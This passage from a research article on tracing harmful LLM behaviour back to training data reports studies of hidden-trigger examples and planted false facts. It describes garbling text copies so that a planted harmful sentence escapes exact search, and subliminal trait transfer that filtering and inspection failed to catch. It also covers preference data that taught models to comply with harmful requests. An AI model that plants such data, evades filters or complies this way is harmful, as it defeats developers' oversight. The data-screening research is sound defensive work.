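TrackStar(*z*, *q*) = cos( G(*z*), G(*q*) )

V is the typical squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimizer already tracks. LESS rescales only the training example's gradient, but TrackStar divides both gradients by √V, which amounts to correcting for the curvature of each parameter separately. Suppose gradients in the two-parameter model are typically about 10 for the English parameter and 1 for the medication parameter. Dividing by these values changes the tablet sentence's gradient to (0.3, 4), the pill story's to (0.1, 2) and the catalog's to (2, 0).

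| Document | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Cosine after dividing by √V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill story | (1, 2) | 11 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Fishing catalog | (20, 0) | 60 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

P is a random projection to 65,536 numbers, and R is a matrix like TRAK's ΦᵀΦ that reduces the weight of directions common to many examples. R combines gradients from the training data and the test questions. If every question has the form "X is located in the following country", this mix stops documents that only share the format from filling the top of the list.

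TrackStar uses only the final checkpoint and ignores most interactions between parameters. These simplifications let Chang and colleagues score all 365 million passages in the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model, using an 87-terabyte index that they could reuse for new questions. TrackStar's top-ranked passages affected the model's factual answers more than BM25's did, although BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact.

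The corrections don't always help. *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*, a blog post, tests them on a small digit classifier and measures how often a training image of the same digit outscores one of a different digit. With misleading, high-magnitude features added to the images, dividing by √V raised this rate from 72.8% to 95.4%. On clean images, it lowered the rate from 100% to 95.4%. Applying R to projected gradients lowered the rate from 71.9% to 64.1%, perhaps because images of the same digit have useful directions in common. These are toy results, as the post acknowledges, but they point to a risk in tracing harmful behavior. The developer wants to ignore what factual questions have in common, but the harm may be exactly what a set of harmful answers shares.

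### What the score is for

Each of these scores needs a target, and the choice of target can matter as much as the formula. The simplest target is a single harmful answer, but the score then reflects the whole answer, not only the harmful part. In one example from *Concept Influence*, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, but it also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. According to influence functions, the most influential themes for this answer included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

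Paulo and colleagues instead used a set of answers. They weighted each answer's gradient by its rating from the judge model minus the average rating for the same question. Better-aligned answers get higher ratings. For example, if four answers to a question get ratings of 9, 9, 8 and 2, the average is 7 and the weights are 2, 2, 1 and −5. The weights add up to zero, so anything all four gradients share, such as the effect of writing in English, cancels out.

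Apart from scaling, this is a standard way to estimate how a model's average rating would change with its parameters. It largely avoids the problem that the share of harmful answers has no usable gradient. The quality of the target still depends on the judge and the questions. With this target, plain cosine similarity between projected gradients at the last checkpoint did almost as well as EK-FAC at choosing which examples to filter out.

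*Concept Influence* takes as its target a direction inside the model that stands for a trait. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. If *a*(*x*) is that list at one layer for a text *x*, and *v* is a direction associated with the trait, the target is

*f*ᵥ(*x*) = *v* · *a*(*x*)

For the answer about revenge, scoring with an "evil" direction turned up themes such as slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality. These look much more relevant, though only retraining can show whether they have more effect. If the direction also responds to text that only discusses evil, a history of slavery will score high whether or not training on it makes the model worse.

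### Scoring examples by their activations

Once a developer has such a direction, a simpler option is to run the training examples through the model and measure how strongly they activate it. A direction used this way is called a probe. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version called a persona vector, which is the average activation on responses that show a trait minus the average on responses that don't. Software can produce this vector from a written description of the trait.

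*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. Like the evidence from the "toxic persona" feature, this suggests that fine-tuning can bring out a persona the model already had.

The quickest score, called a vector filter, is *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*) for a prompt *x* and training response *y*. Projection difference also subtracts the score of the model's own response *y*′ to the same prompt:

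*v* · [ *a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′) ]

Suppose a sarcastic training response scores 5 and the model's own response to the same prompt scores 4.8. Another training response scores 2, and the model's own response to that prompt scores −3. The vector filter ranks the sarcastic response higher. Projection difference subtracts the model's own score, which gives the sarcastic response 0.2 and the other one 5. This ranking makes more sense because training a model to do what it already does changes very little.

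*Concept Influence* timed the methods on 1,000 examples. The vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142, and influence functions took 1,161, not counting the time to calculate the curvature matrix. The two faster methods don't need a fine-tuned model, so a developer can screen data before training on it.

### How a probe approximates an influence score

*Concept Influence* argues that these probe scores are approximations of an influence function whose target is the direction *v*. With a minus sign, so that a positive score means the example strengthens the trait, the full score is

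I(*z*) = −∇*f*ᵥ(*x*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Let J(*x*) be the matrix of how the activations for *x* respond to each parameter, and let ∇ₐL(*z*) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations instead of the parameters. By the chain rule, ∇*f*ᵥ(*x*) = J(*x*)ᵀ*v* and ∇L(*z*) = J(*z*)ᵀ∇ₐL(*z*). Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats the curvature as equal in every direction, gives

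I(*z*) ≈ −*v*ᵀ M ∇ₐL(*z*), where M = J(*x*) J(*z*)ᵀ

Replacing M with the identity matrix as well leaves −*v*ᵀ∇ₐL(*z*), which measures how strongly the training example pulls its own activations toward the trait. Projection difference approximates this pull with the difference between the activations for the training response and those for the model's own response. The vector filter uses only the activations for the training response.

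The derivation explains why probes could work, but it is weaker than the term "first-order approximation" suggests. An ordinary first-order approximation becomes accurate as the change shrinks, but this one isn't guaranteed to, because M doesn't approach the identity matrix.

M is also the part that describes generalization. It measures how much a parameter change caused by the training example *z* alters the activations for the test prompt *x*. Without M, the formula no longer contains *x*, so an example gets the same score whether its effect spreads to every topic or stays within its own. In emergent misalignment, developers want to know how far the effect spreads. The retraining tests in *Concept Influence* are consistent with this limitation. The faster scores did well on data close to the test questions but were less reliable on data such as flawed math solutions.

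Probe scores agreed more with each other than with influence functions, and *Concept Influence* concludes that the two families measure different kinds of influence.

### Finding harmful examples and predicting removal

Researchers often test attribution scores by planting bad examples in the training data and checking whether the scores find them. Garima and colleagues mislabeled 10% of the photos in CIFAR-10. TracIn put more than 80% of the mislabeled photos in the top fifth of its ranking, while two other methods found fewer than half. But when *TRAK* measured how well scores predict the results of retraining, TracIn did much worse than TRAK. A method that is good at spotting unusual examples may not accurately predict what happens when a developer removes them.

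*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepT, the method with the most impressive detection results. RepT gives each example a two-part signature. The first part is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarize the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which indicates how the model would have to change to begin that response. The score is the cosine similarity between the signatures of a training example and a harmful answer.

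In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 250 harmful examples mixed with 4,750 harmless ones. Among the 100 training examples that RepT ranked highest for each harmful answer, 99.6% on average were harmful. The figure was 42.5% for LESS and 5.6% for influence functions, and random picks would give 5%. RepT did equally well at finding examples with a hidden trigger.

This is near-perfect detection of examples already labeled harmful. The planted examples and the test requests came from the same collection, so a score that only measured whether a request was harmful would pick out the planted examples even if they hadn't affected the model. The model produced harmful responses to 0.53% of test requests after training on harmless data alone and 100% after training on the mixture, so the 250 examples did cause harm as a group, but that comparison doesn't involve RepT's scores.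 Li and colleagues describe the examples RepT finds as causes, but their main experiments don't retrain the model without those examples, so they can't show which of the 250 matter or how many a developer would have to delete.

Paulo and colleagues' results show that the better method for detecting harmful examples may not be the better one for choosing which to remove. They compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier that flags harmful requests and responses. On a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. But EK-FAC was at least as good for choosing what to filter out. When all of the advice was bad, removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect on misalignment, whereas removing the 20% with the highest EK-FAC scores reduced it from 45% to 40%.

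Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, tested prediction directly by fine-tuning a 500-million-parameter model on different subsets of data. They calculated linear datamodeling scores, where 1 means the outcomes were ranked perfectly. The table gives the average score over four datasets and the score for SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses.

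| Method | What it compares | Average | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Words, weighted by rarity | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| RDS | Last-layer activations | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| TracIn | Gradients, by dot product | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LESS | Adam-corrected gradients, by cosine | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| LoGra | Projected gradients with a curvature correction | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| AirRep | Text representations trained for attribution | 0.26 | 0.46 |

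The gradient methods did better with more corrections, but all the scores were low. Word overlap did nearly as well as LESS on the safety data and far worse on the other three datasets. Raw activations were poor predictors, so it isn't safe to assume that a method like RepT would do well on this test.

Sun and colleagues' own method, AirRep, did best even though it uses no gradients when it scores an example. It learned its representations from the measured results of fine-tuning small models on 10,000 subsets of other data. Comparing representations can therefore predict the results of retraining, at least in small models, if the representations were learned from retraining experiments.

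## Where matching text and causal effect come apart

The comparison of TrackStar with BM25 suggested that the best way to find text that states a fact may not be the best way to find text that affects the model's answer. Most of the evidence for this comes from factual questions, because researchers can identify the sentences that state a given fact, while nobody has a list of the sentences that led a model to give a piece of bad medical advice.

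### Finding the sentence that states a fact

In *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues (2022) tested attribution methods using about 552,000 encyclopedia sentences, labeled with the facts they express, and 31,000 fill-in-the-blank questions about the same facts. A sentence counted as a correct source if it expressed the fact needed to answer the question.

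Computing gradients for every sentence would have taken too long, so each method ranked a shorter list for each question. The list contained all the correct sources, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random sentences with the same answer and 100 other random sentences. Using the shorter list made the task easier for the other methods but not for BM25, because all of BM25's top results were still on it.

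BM25 still ranked highest, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. TracIn scored 0.53, even after tuning, and a comparison of internal activations scored 0.51. Adding TracIn's scores to BM25's raised the result only to 0.80.

Akyürek and colleagues attribute part of TracIn's weakness to saturation, meaning that gradients become too small to compare once a model has learned a fact. Consistent with this, TracIn's score fell from about 0.47 to 0.29 when they switched to a model they had fine-tuned on the sentences. But saturation should lower scores most on facts the model knew before fine-tuning, and TracIn scored 0.29 both on those and on newly learned facts.

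A bigger problem is that the test assumes a sentence stating a fact caused the model's answer. As a group, the sentences did teach the model something, because fine-tuning on them raised the share of questions with a correct answer among its top three guesses from 24% to 47%. But the main comparison used the model from before that fine-tuning, which had seen Wikipedia in pretraining but not these training examples. When TracIn ranked a fact-stating sentence low, the ranking may have been wrong, or the sentence may have had little influence.

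### One more training step

Chang and colleagues separated these two possibilities by measuring both for the same rankings. Their 8-billion-parameter model had trained on two passes through C4, a 160-billion-token collection of English web text. They tested 5,415 facts with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with each of several methods, including BM25, TrackStar, and a neural search model called Gecko.

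Their first measure was whether the passages stated the fact. Another language model judged this, and it was wrong in 11% to 13% of the cases that people checked by hand.

The second measure, which they call the tail-patch score, was how much a passage affects the answer. Starting from the finished model, they took one more training step on a single retrieved passage *z* and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer:

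tail-patch(*z*) = *p*(answer after one step on *z*) − *p*(answer before)

They averaged this over the ten passages for each fact and over all the facts.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04 |
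| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about 2.5 times as much as BM25's did.

BM25's lower score on the second measure probably wasn't due to retrieving some passages that didn't state the fact. A smaller test used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. Training on a sentence that stated the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.41 for sentences BM25 retrieved and 0.90 for those TrackStar retrieved, so even a perfect search for the fact would have scored lower than TrackStar.

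TrackStar's results show how a passage can support an answer without stating it. Asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have based its answer on the man's first name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave Amsterdam as his birthplace. Overall, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. Some passages were noise, such as a podcast advertisement ranked first for a question about where Cadillac began.

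Similarly, a page that never mentions medication could contribute to the advice about tablets by making "you no longer need it" a more likely way to end a sentence.

### What the extra step can't tell us

The tail-patch test suits gradient methods. The approximation behind TracIn is that a small training step on a passage changes the loss on an answer in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. TrackStar compares corrected versions of these gradients at the final checkpoint, where the test's extra step also starts, so the test measures something close to what TrackStar calculates. This doesn't guarantee a good result, since the plain dot product is even closer to the approximation and the passages it picked had almost no effect. Chang and colleagues think their corrections help by removing noise.

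Adding a passage at the end of training also has a different effect from removing it from the start. Suppose the model learned early on from one page that Carleton College is in the United States. By the end of training it has little left to learn from that page, so one more reading barely changes the answer and the page gets a low score. Yet without the page, the model might never have learned the fact. Conversely, removing a page with a high score may change nothing, because other pages teach the same thing.

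Results about facts may not fully apply to harmful behavior. A passage that states a fact usually has to name the person or place involved, but harmful advice can be worded in many ways, so a text search has fewer specific terms to match.

Rankings by matching text and by causal effect move closer together as models improve. The passages TrackStar picked stated the fact more often as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as training went on. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on passages that state the facts. Even at 8 billion parameters, though, a large gap remained between TrackStar and BM25.

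This seems to conflict with the results of Grosse and colleagues, who found that the most influential passages for a reply about being shut down shared less wording with the reply when the model was larger. But both findings could be true, because a passage that states a college's location nearly always contains the college's name, whereas a story about a computer pleading for its life can use almost any words. As models grow, text search may become a better guide to where they learned their facts but a worse guide to where they learned their behavior. The evidence for the claim about behavior is thin. It comes from a small number of replies and from influence estimates that nobody checked by retraining.

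### Removing the top ten examples

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) removed examples and retrained in *DATE-LM*, a collection of tests for attribution methods. They fine-tuned three models on 285 facts from Akyürek and colleagues' dataset, with ten supporting examples for each fact and 5,000 unrelated examples.

BM25 was again far better at finding the supporting examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, its top 50 results contained 87% of them on average, compared with 4% for LESS. The researchers then removed the ten highest-ranked examples and retrained. The table gives the share of questions the retrained model still answered correctly, so a lower number means the removal had more effect.

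| Model | BM25 | Activation similarity | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49.3% | 57.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.7% | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.0% | 29.3% |

Removing the examples that LESS chose did the most damage in all three models, even though most of those examples didn't state the facts. This is better evidence than the tail-patch test because it measures the effect of removal directly.

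The table doesn't show how large the removal effects were. The researchers used only questions that the original model had answered correctly in all five rounds of testing, so every model started at 100%. Some of the decline would probably have occurred after any retraining, because a new model would get some of those questions wrong by chance, and a random-removal baseline would have shown how much. The methods can still be compared fairly, since they all started from the same questions.

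Jiao and colleagues suspected that BM25 did so well at finding examples because the questions and the supporting examples shared so many words. They therefore built a second test with less overlap by changing the answers in training examples, although their introduction calls this paraphrasing. In one example, they changed the country where caciocavallo cheese was created from Italy to Canada. They changed half of the examples for each of 20 answers in this way and fine-tuned the models on the result.

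Llama 3.1 8B gave the planted wrong answer to 43.6% of new questions, compared with 1.9% without the training data containing it. For example, it said that Pietro Ferrero, an Italian, had died in Canada. A training sentence about cheese shares hardly any words with a question about Ferrero, so a text search has little to match except the answer. For this model, BM25's top 50 results contained 31% of the relevant examples, compared with 63% for gradient cosine.

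*DATE-LM* also reports results after removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each changed answer. Llama 3.1 8B still gave the planted answer to 27.3% of the test questions with BM25's choices removed, 23.0% with LESS's and only 1.0% with gradient cosine's. The gap between gradient cosine and the other two methods is large enough to take seriously. For Pythia 1B, the rates were 17.9% for BM25 and 12.7% for gradient cosine, but the dataset sizes imply that this test had at most about 25 questions, so the difference amounts to one or two questions.

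### Harmful examples and refusals

*DATE-LM* does not report a BM25 score for its toxicity test, so it does not show how well BM25 finds harmful examples. It compares activation similarity, gradient methods and safety classifiers. The test hides between 66 and 97 harmful examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version adds 66 to 121 examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

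The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the harmful examples come first and below 0.01 for a random order. These are the averages over three datasets for Llama 3.1 8B, along with WildGuard, which doesn't depend on the model:

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
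| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Attribution methods often wrongly flagged refusals as harmful examples. BM25 would probably flag them too, because a request for help with a crime uses the same words whether the assistant complies or refuses. Deleting the refusals could make the model worse, since they teach it to decline.

The researchers also retrained models on the version of the data without refusals, after removing the 30 examples that each method ranked highest. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave fully harmful answers 55.3% of the time after removal with LESS and 74.0% after removal with activation similarity. Activation similarity, the better detector, again appears to have been worse for choosing what to remove.

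However, the rate was 60.0% with nothing removed and 56.0% when the model trained on no harmful examples. Removing examples that were nearly all harmful should not raise the rate by 14 points, so the increase is most likely noise. The results average five rounds of sampled answers, which doesn't account for variation between training runs.

### Documents that show how to do something

BM25 can fail even when nobody has tampered with the data, because a model may learn a method from one document and apply it to a problem the document never mentions. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024) looked for this in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining passages for 40 factual questions and 40 simple math problems per model. They then searched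 each question's top 500 passages for its answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Math problems with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, so its lower figure for facts doesn't mean that larger models depend less on passages containing the answer. Some passages that contained the answers were in Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for the English wording would have missed them.

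In part of the sample, Ruis and colleagues found passages with solution steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, so the math answers weren't simply missing from the data. But these passages weren't in the top 500, which makes it less likely that models answer sums such as 36 + 59 just by repeating them from the training data, although Ai2's models may differ from Cohere's.

The influential passages often demonstrated a method. For slope problems, the 100 most influential passages included code or a formula for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line through two points. Passages with a high influence score for one slope problem also tended to have a high score for slope problems with different numbers. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly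 lacked this pattern, so a shared format doesn't explain it.

The 5 million passages were only a small part of the pretraining data, and the rest might contain rare passages that state the answers and have much more influence. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such basic arithmetic. They also left out the influence of fine-tuning data and didn't repeat pretraining without the passages. But in a separate fine-tuning experiment, they found that removing examples with high influence scores lowered accuracy more than removing random examples or those chosen by gradient similarity.

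The car repair threads that never suggest asking an expert could affect medical advice in the same way.

### Passages that outlast their matches

Ruis and colleagues rely mainly on influence estimates, but Liu and colleagues retrained models after deleting 50-token passages from the training data. The new model could still complete about 40% of the deleted passages. The share was similar for models from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 33.6 billion tokens.

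They also tried filters that removed more than exact copies. The strictest deleted any 50-token stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The retrained model could then complete only about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

The researchers took a random sample of the passages that the models could still complete, searched the original data for similar text, and found near-copies every time. This is fairly encouraging for text matching, because in most cases the source did resemble the output and the exact search was just too strict to find it. A developer who deletes the wellness blog should also look for versions with a word or two changed.

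But someone who wants to avoid detection can remove the matches between the training text and the model's output. Liu and colleagues took texts that were too recent for the models to have seen, including a social media post about tokenization, and created up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, choosing different positions each time. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 500 million parameters could complete the original post word for word.

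Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked well, because a string like "THIS Is A stRing" has different tokens from the ordinary version. Splitting the text into short pieces and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed. Larger models were generally better at reconstructing the original text. An attacker could use the same techniques to plant a harmful sentence that an exact token search would miss.

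The garbled copies still contain the text in scattered form, so a more flexible search might find them. For example, ignoring case would remove the differences created by switching letters between upper and lower case.

### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Sometimes there is no text to reconstruct. In the misalignment experiment by Cloud and colleagues, described earlier, a model picked up harmful behavior from number sequences. They call this subliminal learning, and their main experiments show it with a more benign trait.

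The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to love owls. This model, the teacher, then continued lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". A filter kept only responses in a strict numerical format. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the remaining responses and asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was. They repeated this with other animals and with trees.

Student models named their teacher's favorite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). This control works like a replacement test because both groups trained on number sequences and differed in which teacher wrote them. The experiment therefore gives strong causal evidence about the dataset as a whole, even though searching it for the word "owl" would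 find nothing.

The same thing happened when teachers wrote code or worked through math problems. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), an earlier summary of the work, describes filtering a misaligned teacher's math reasoning to keep only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. Students trained on the filtered solutions still became misaligned.

The researchers tried to detect the traits in the data by asking language models to classify it, including it in a model's prompt, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. The prompting result is the most informative, because it means that training on the numbers changes a model in a way that reading them in a prompt does not.

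### Why the two models have to match

Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers contained a coded message about owls, any capable model might be able to learn it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. In the abstract of the published paper, Cloud and colleagues write that the two base models must be the same or "behaviourally matched".

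Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. If a teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, regardless of what those outputs are about.

A simplified version shows why. Let the student have parameters θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J describe how the model's output on a number prompt responds to each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters move by

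η Jᵀ J Δ

To check whether this is a move toward the teacher, take its dot product with Δ:

Δ · (η Jᵀ J Δ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher unless their outputs on the prompt are identical.

Suppose the model has two parameters. The first mainly affects how it continues number lists, and the second controls its preference for owls but also slightly affects the numbers. Giving the teacher the trait changed its parameters by Δ = (1, 2), and the sensitivity of the numbers to the two parameters is J = (3, 1). The teacher's output therefore differs from the student's by 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. With a step size of 0.01, the student's parameters move by 0.01 × 5 × (3, 1) = (0.15, 0.05). The owl parameter increases even though the training data contained only numbers.

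A student with different starting parameters may use its second parameter for something else, so copying the teacher's numbers wouldn't tend to make that student prefer owls. The theorem also covers only one small training step, so it doesn't predict how strong the preference will be after a full training run.

Gradient scores could in principle detect a connection that a text search can't. In the two-parameter example, training on the numbers and training on an answer that praises owls both increase the second parameter, so their gradients have a positive dot product. In a real model, the signal in any one list of numbers may be too weak to stand out, in which case a developer would need to compare whole datasets.

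According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favorite animals are simple traits and that the detailed mechanism is unclear. *Subliminal Learning* reports the effect in both closed and open-weight models, but how general it is remains in some doubt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which would limit the training methods that carry the risk, though LoRA is very widely used. That paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it leaves open whether LoRA also explains the results for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, where the effect has been reliable.

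## Removal tests that reduced a harmful behavior

Several teams have ranked training data by its estimated contribution to a harmful behavior, removed the top-ranked data and retrained the model. In the experiments below, this reduced the frequency of the behavior by between a tenth and more than four-fifths. The size of the reduction depended as much on the data as on the ranking method.

### When every example is bad

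Paulo and colleagues had a hard task because all of their career-advice examples were bad. Removing the most influential 20% lowered misalignment only from about 45% to 40%, a relative cut of 11%, while random removal changed little. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised misalignment to almost 55%.

The increase probably occurred because the low-scoring examples, though also bad advice, were merely unhelpful and diluted the worse ones, so removing them left a more extreme dataset. In one of the most influential examples, a paralegal who wants to move into tech asks about programming courses, and the response recommends outdated languages such as COBOL or a certificate in typewriting. In one of the least influential, an engineer with 14 years of experience asks for an advanced course in Scrum, a way of organizing software projects, and the response suggests a free introduction for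 beginners.

The reduction was so small because the data was redundant. A random 5% of the data was enough for the full effect, and removing the top 20% left 16 times that amount. The 5-point drop is good evidence that some examples are more harmful than others, but it doesn't make the top 20% the source of the behavior, because the rest was more than enough to produce it.

Training only on selected examples changed the misalignment rate much more than removing selected examples did. Paulo and colleagues divided the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained on each group separately. The most influential group gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random 10% of the data, and the least influential group gave a rate about 20 points lower. The rate fell unevenly from group to group but broadly followed the influence scores, so the ranking is informative for the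 middle groups too.

A single pass through 1% of the data (59 examples) caused little misalignment. But that pass lasted only four training steps, and the learning rate normally takes ten to reach its full value. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the usual number of steps, the most influential 1% caused most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, while the least influential 1% caused very little.

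Simpler rankings did worse. WildGuard's ratings had failed to identify examples whose removal reduced misalignment, and removing the examples it rated least harmful raised misalignment only to about 47%. Ranking by length or training loss was hardly better than random. Paulo and colleagues also had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. The researchers say they cannot convincingly explain what makes one piece of bad advice more damaging than another.

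### Preference pairs that rewarded compliance

Filtering worked much better on a behavior that nobody had planted. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026) compared OLMo 2 7B just before and just after preference training. The earlier version refused certain harmful requests, but the later version complied with them if they included a formatting instruction. For example, the later version always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request added "no more than 50 words". The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

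To build a probe for this behavior, the researchers had xAI's model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 for which only the later model gave a harmful answer, and only with a formatting instruction. They then calculated

*v* = average over the 150 requests of [ *a*(*x*, later model's answer) − *a*(*x*, earlier model's answer) ]

score of a pair = cos( *v*, *a*(*x*, preferred response) − *a*(*x*, rejected response) )

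where *a* stands for the earlier model's activations, averaged over the tokens. A high score means that the pair rewards the same kind of change that the model went on to make. As a check on the probe, the researchers added *v* to the earlier model's activations while it was answering. It started to comply with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction.

The highest-ranked of the 378,000 preference pairs had harmful or explicit prompts, often with detailed instructions about tone and format. The preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. One prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance.

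Goodfire then changed the data, repeated preference training from the earlier checkpoint, and tested each new model on 120 requests from real users, with 100 answers to each. The reductions are relative to a model retrained on the unchanged data.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers | Effect on math scores |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs (8%) | 63% | None noticeable |
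| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | Small drop |
| Remove every pair involving any of four source models | 84% | No significant change |

Removing or swapping pairs also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. The 78% overstates how much of the behavior came from the original pairs, because the swapped pairs also trained the model to refuse.

The 84% reduction doesn't show that filtering by source is more precise, because it came from a much larger deletion. Ai2 had created the preference data by sampling responses from a pool of 20 language models. GPT-4o graded the responses, the best one became the preferred response, and a random other one became the rejected response. Goodfire found the four models whose preferred responses appeared most often among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, and dropped every pair that included a response from any of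 them. If all 20 models contributed equally, that would remove about 37% of the data, or 140,000 pairs. Each ranking method led to a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with the 150 requests individually and used the closest match.

Goodfire compared the probe with random removal, with an adaptation of LESS to preference pairs, and with a language-model judge. The judge, GPT-5-mini, rated the toxicity of both responses in each pair, and Goodfire ranked the pairs by the difference. With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe reduced harmful answers the most, but with the smallest removals, LESS and the judge reduced them more. A developer willing to delete only a few pairs might therefore prefer LESS or the judge, although this part of the comparison is less certain. Sampling 100 answers per prompt doesn't capture the variation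 between training runs, and Goodfire gives no figure for that variation. A 63% reduction is probably too large to be noise, but a small difference between two methods may be noise.

The probe ranked all the pairs in about 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor, which cost $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500. These figures leave out sampling and scoring 3.2 million answers to find the 150 requests used to build the probe. Scoring those answers would cost about $2,100 if the price per answer were the same as for judging the training data. LESS used the same 150 requests, so it shares that cost, but the judge doesn't need them. The probe is cheap to run again on new data, but the judge may be cheaper for a single search.

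Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found the same problem in Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. They measured how strongly a model's internal activations represented each concept in the preferred and rejected responses, and used the differences to predict what preference training would change. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes when concepts were measured across the whole dataset, and 58% for particular kinds of prompt. After training on Dolci, Llama 3.1 8B was more willing to answer dangerous requests presented as fiction, because many preferred responses had accepted that framing.

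Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of this work, reports that training on a corrected version of the data restored the refusals while keeping a similar gain in general performance. The corrections worked less well on narrower behaviors. The model still invented some links when users asked for help with sensitive topics, and it still flattered users who proposed nonsensical theories of physics. The method also found a group of pairs that rewarded stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Ai2 points out that few researchers would think to test for this. A text search couldn't find it either, because it starts from an output that somebody has already noticed.

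### Harmful examples among ordinary ones

*Concept Influence* tested removal on four fine-tuning datasets of opinions, medical advice, code and math solutions. Half of the data was ordinary and half was bad. For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and trained again. A language model then rated the new models' answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

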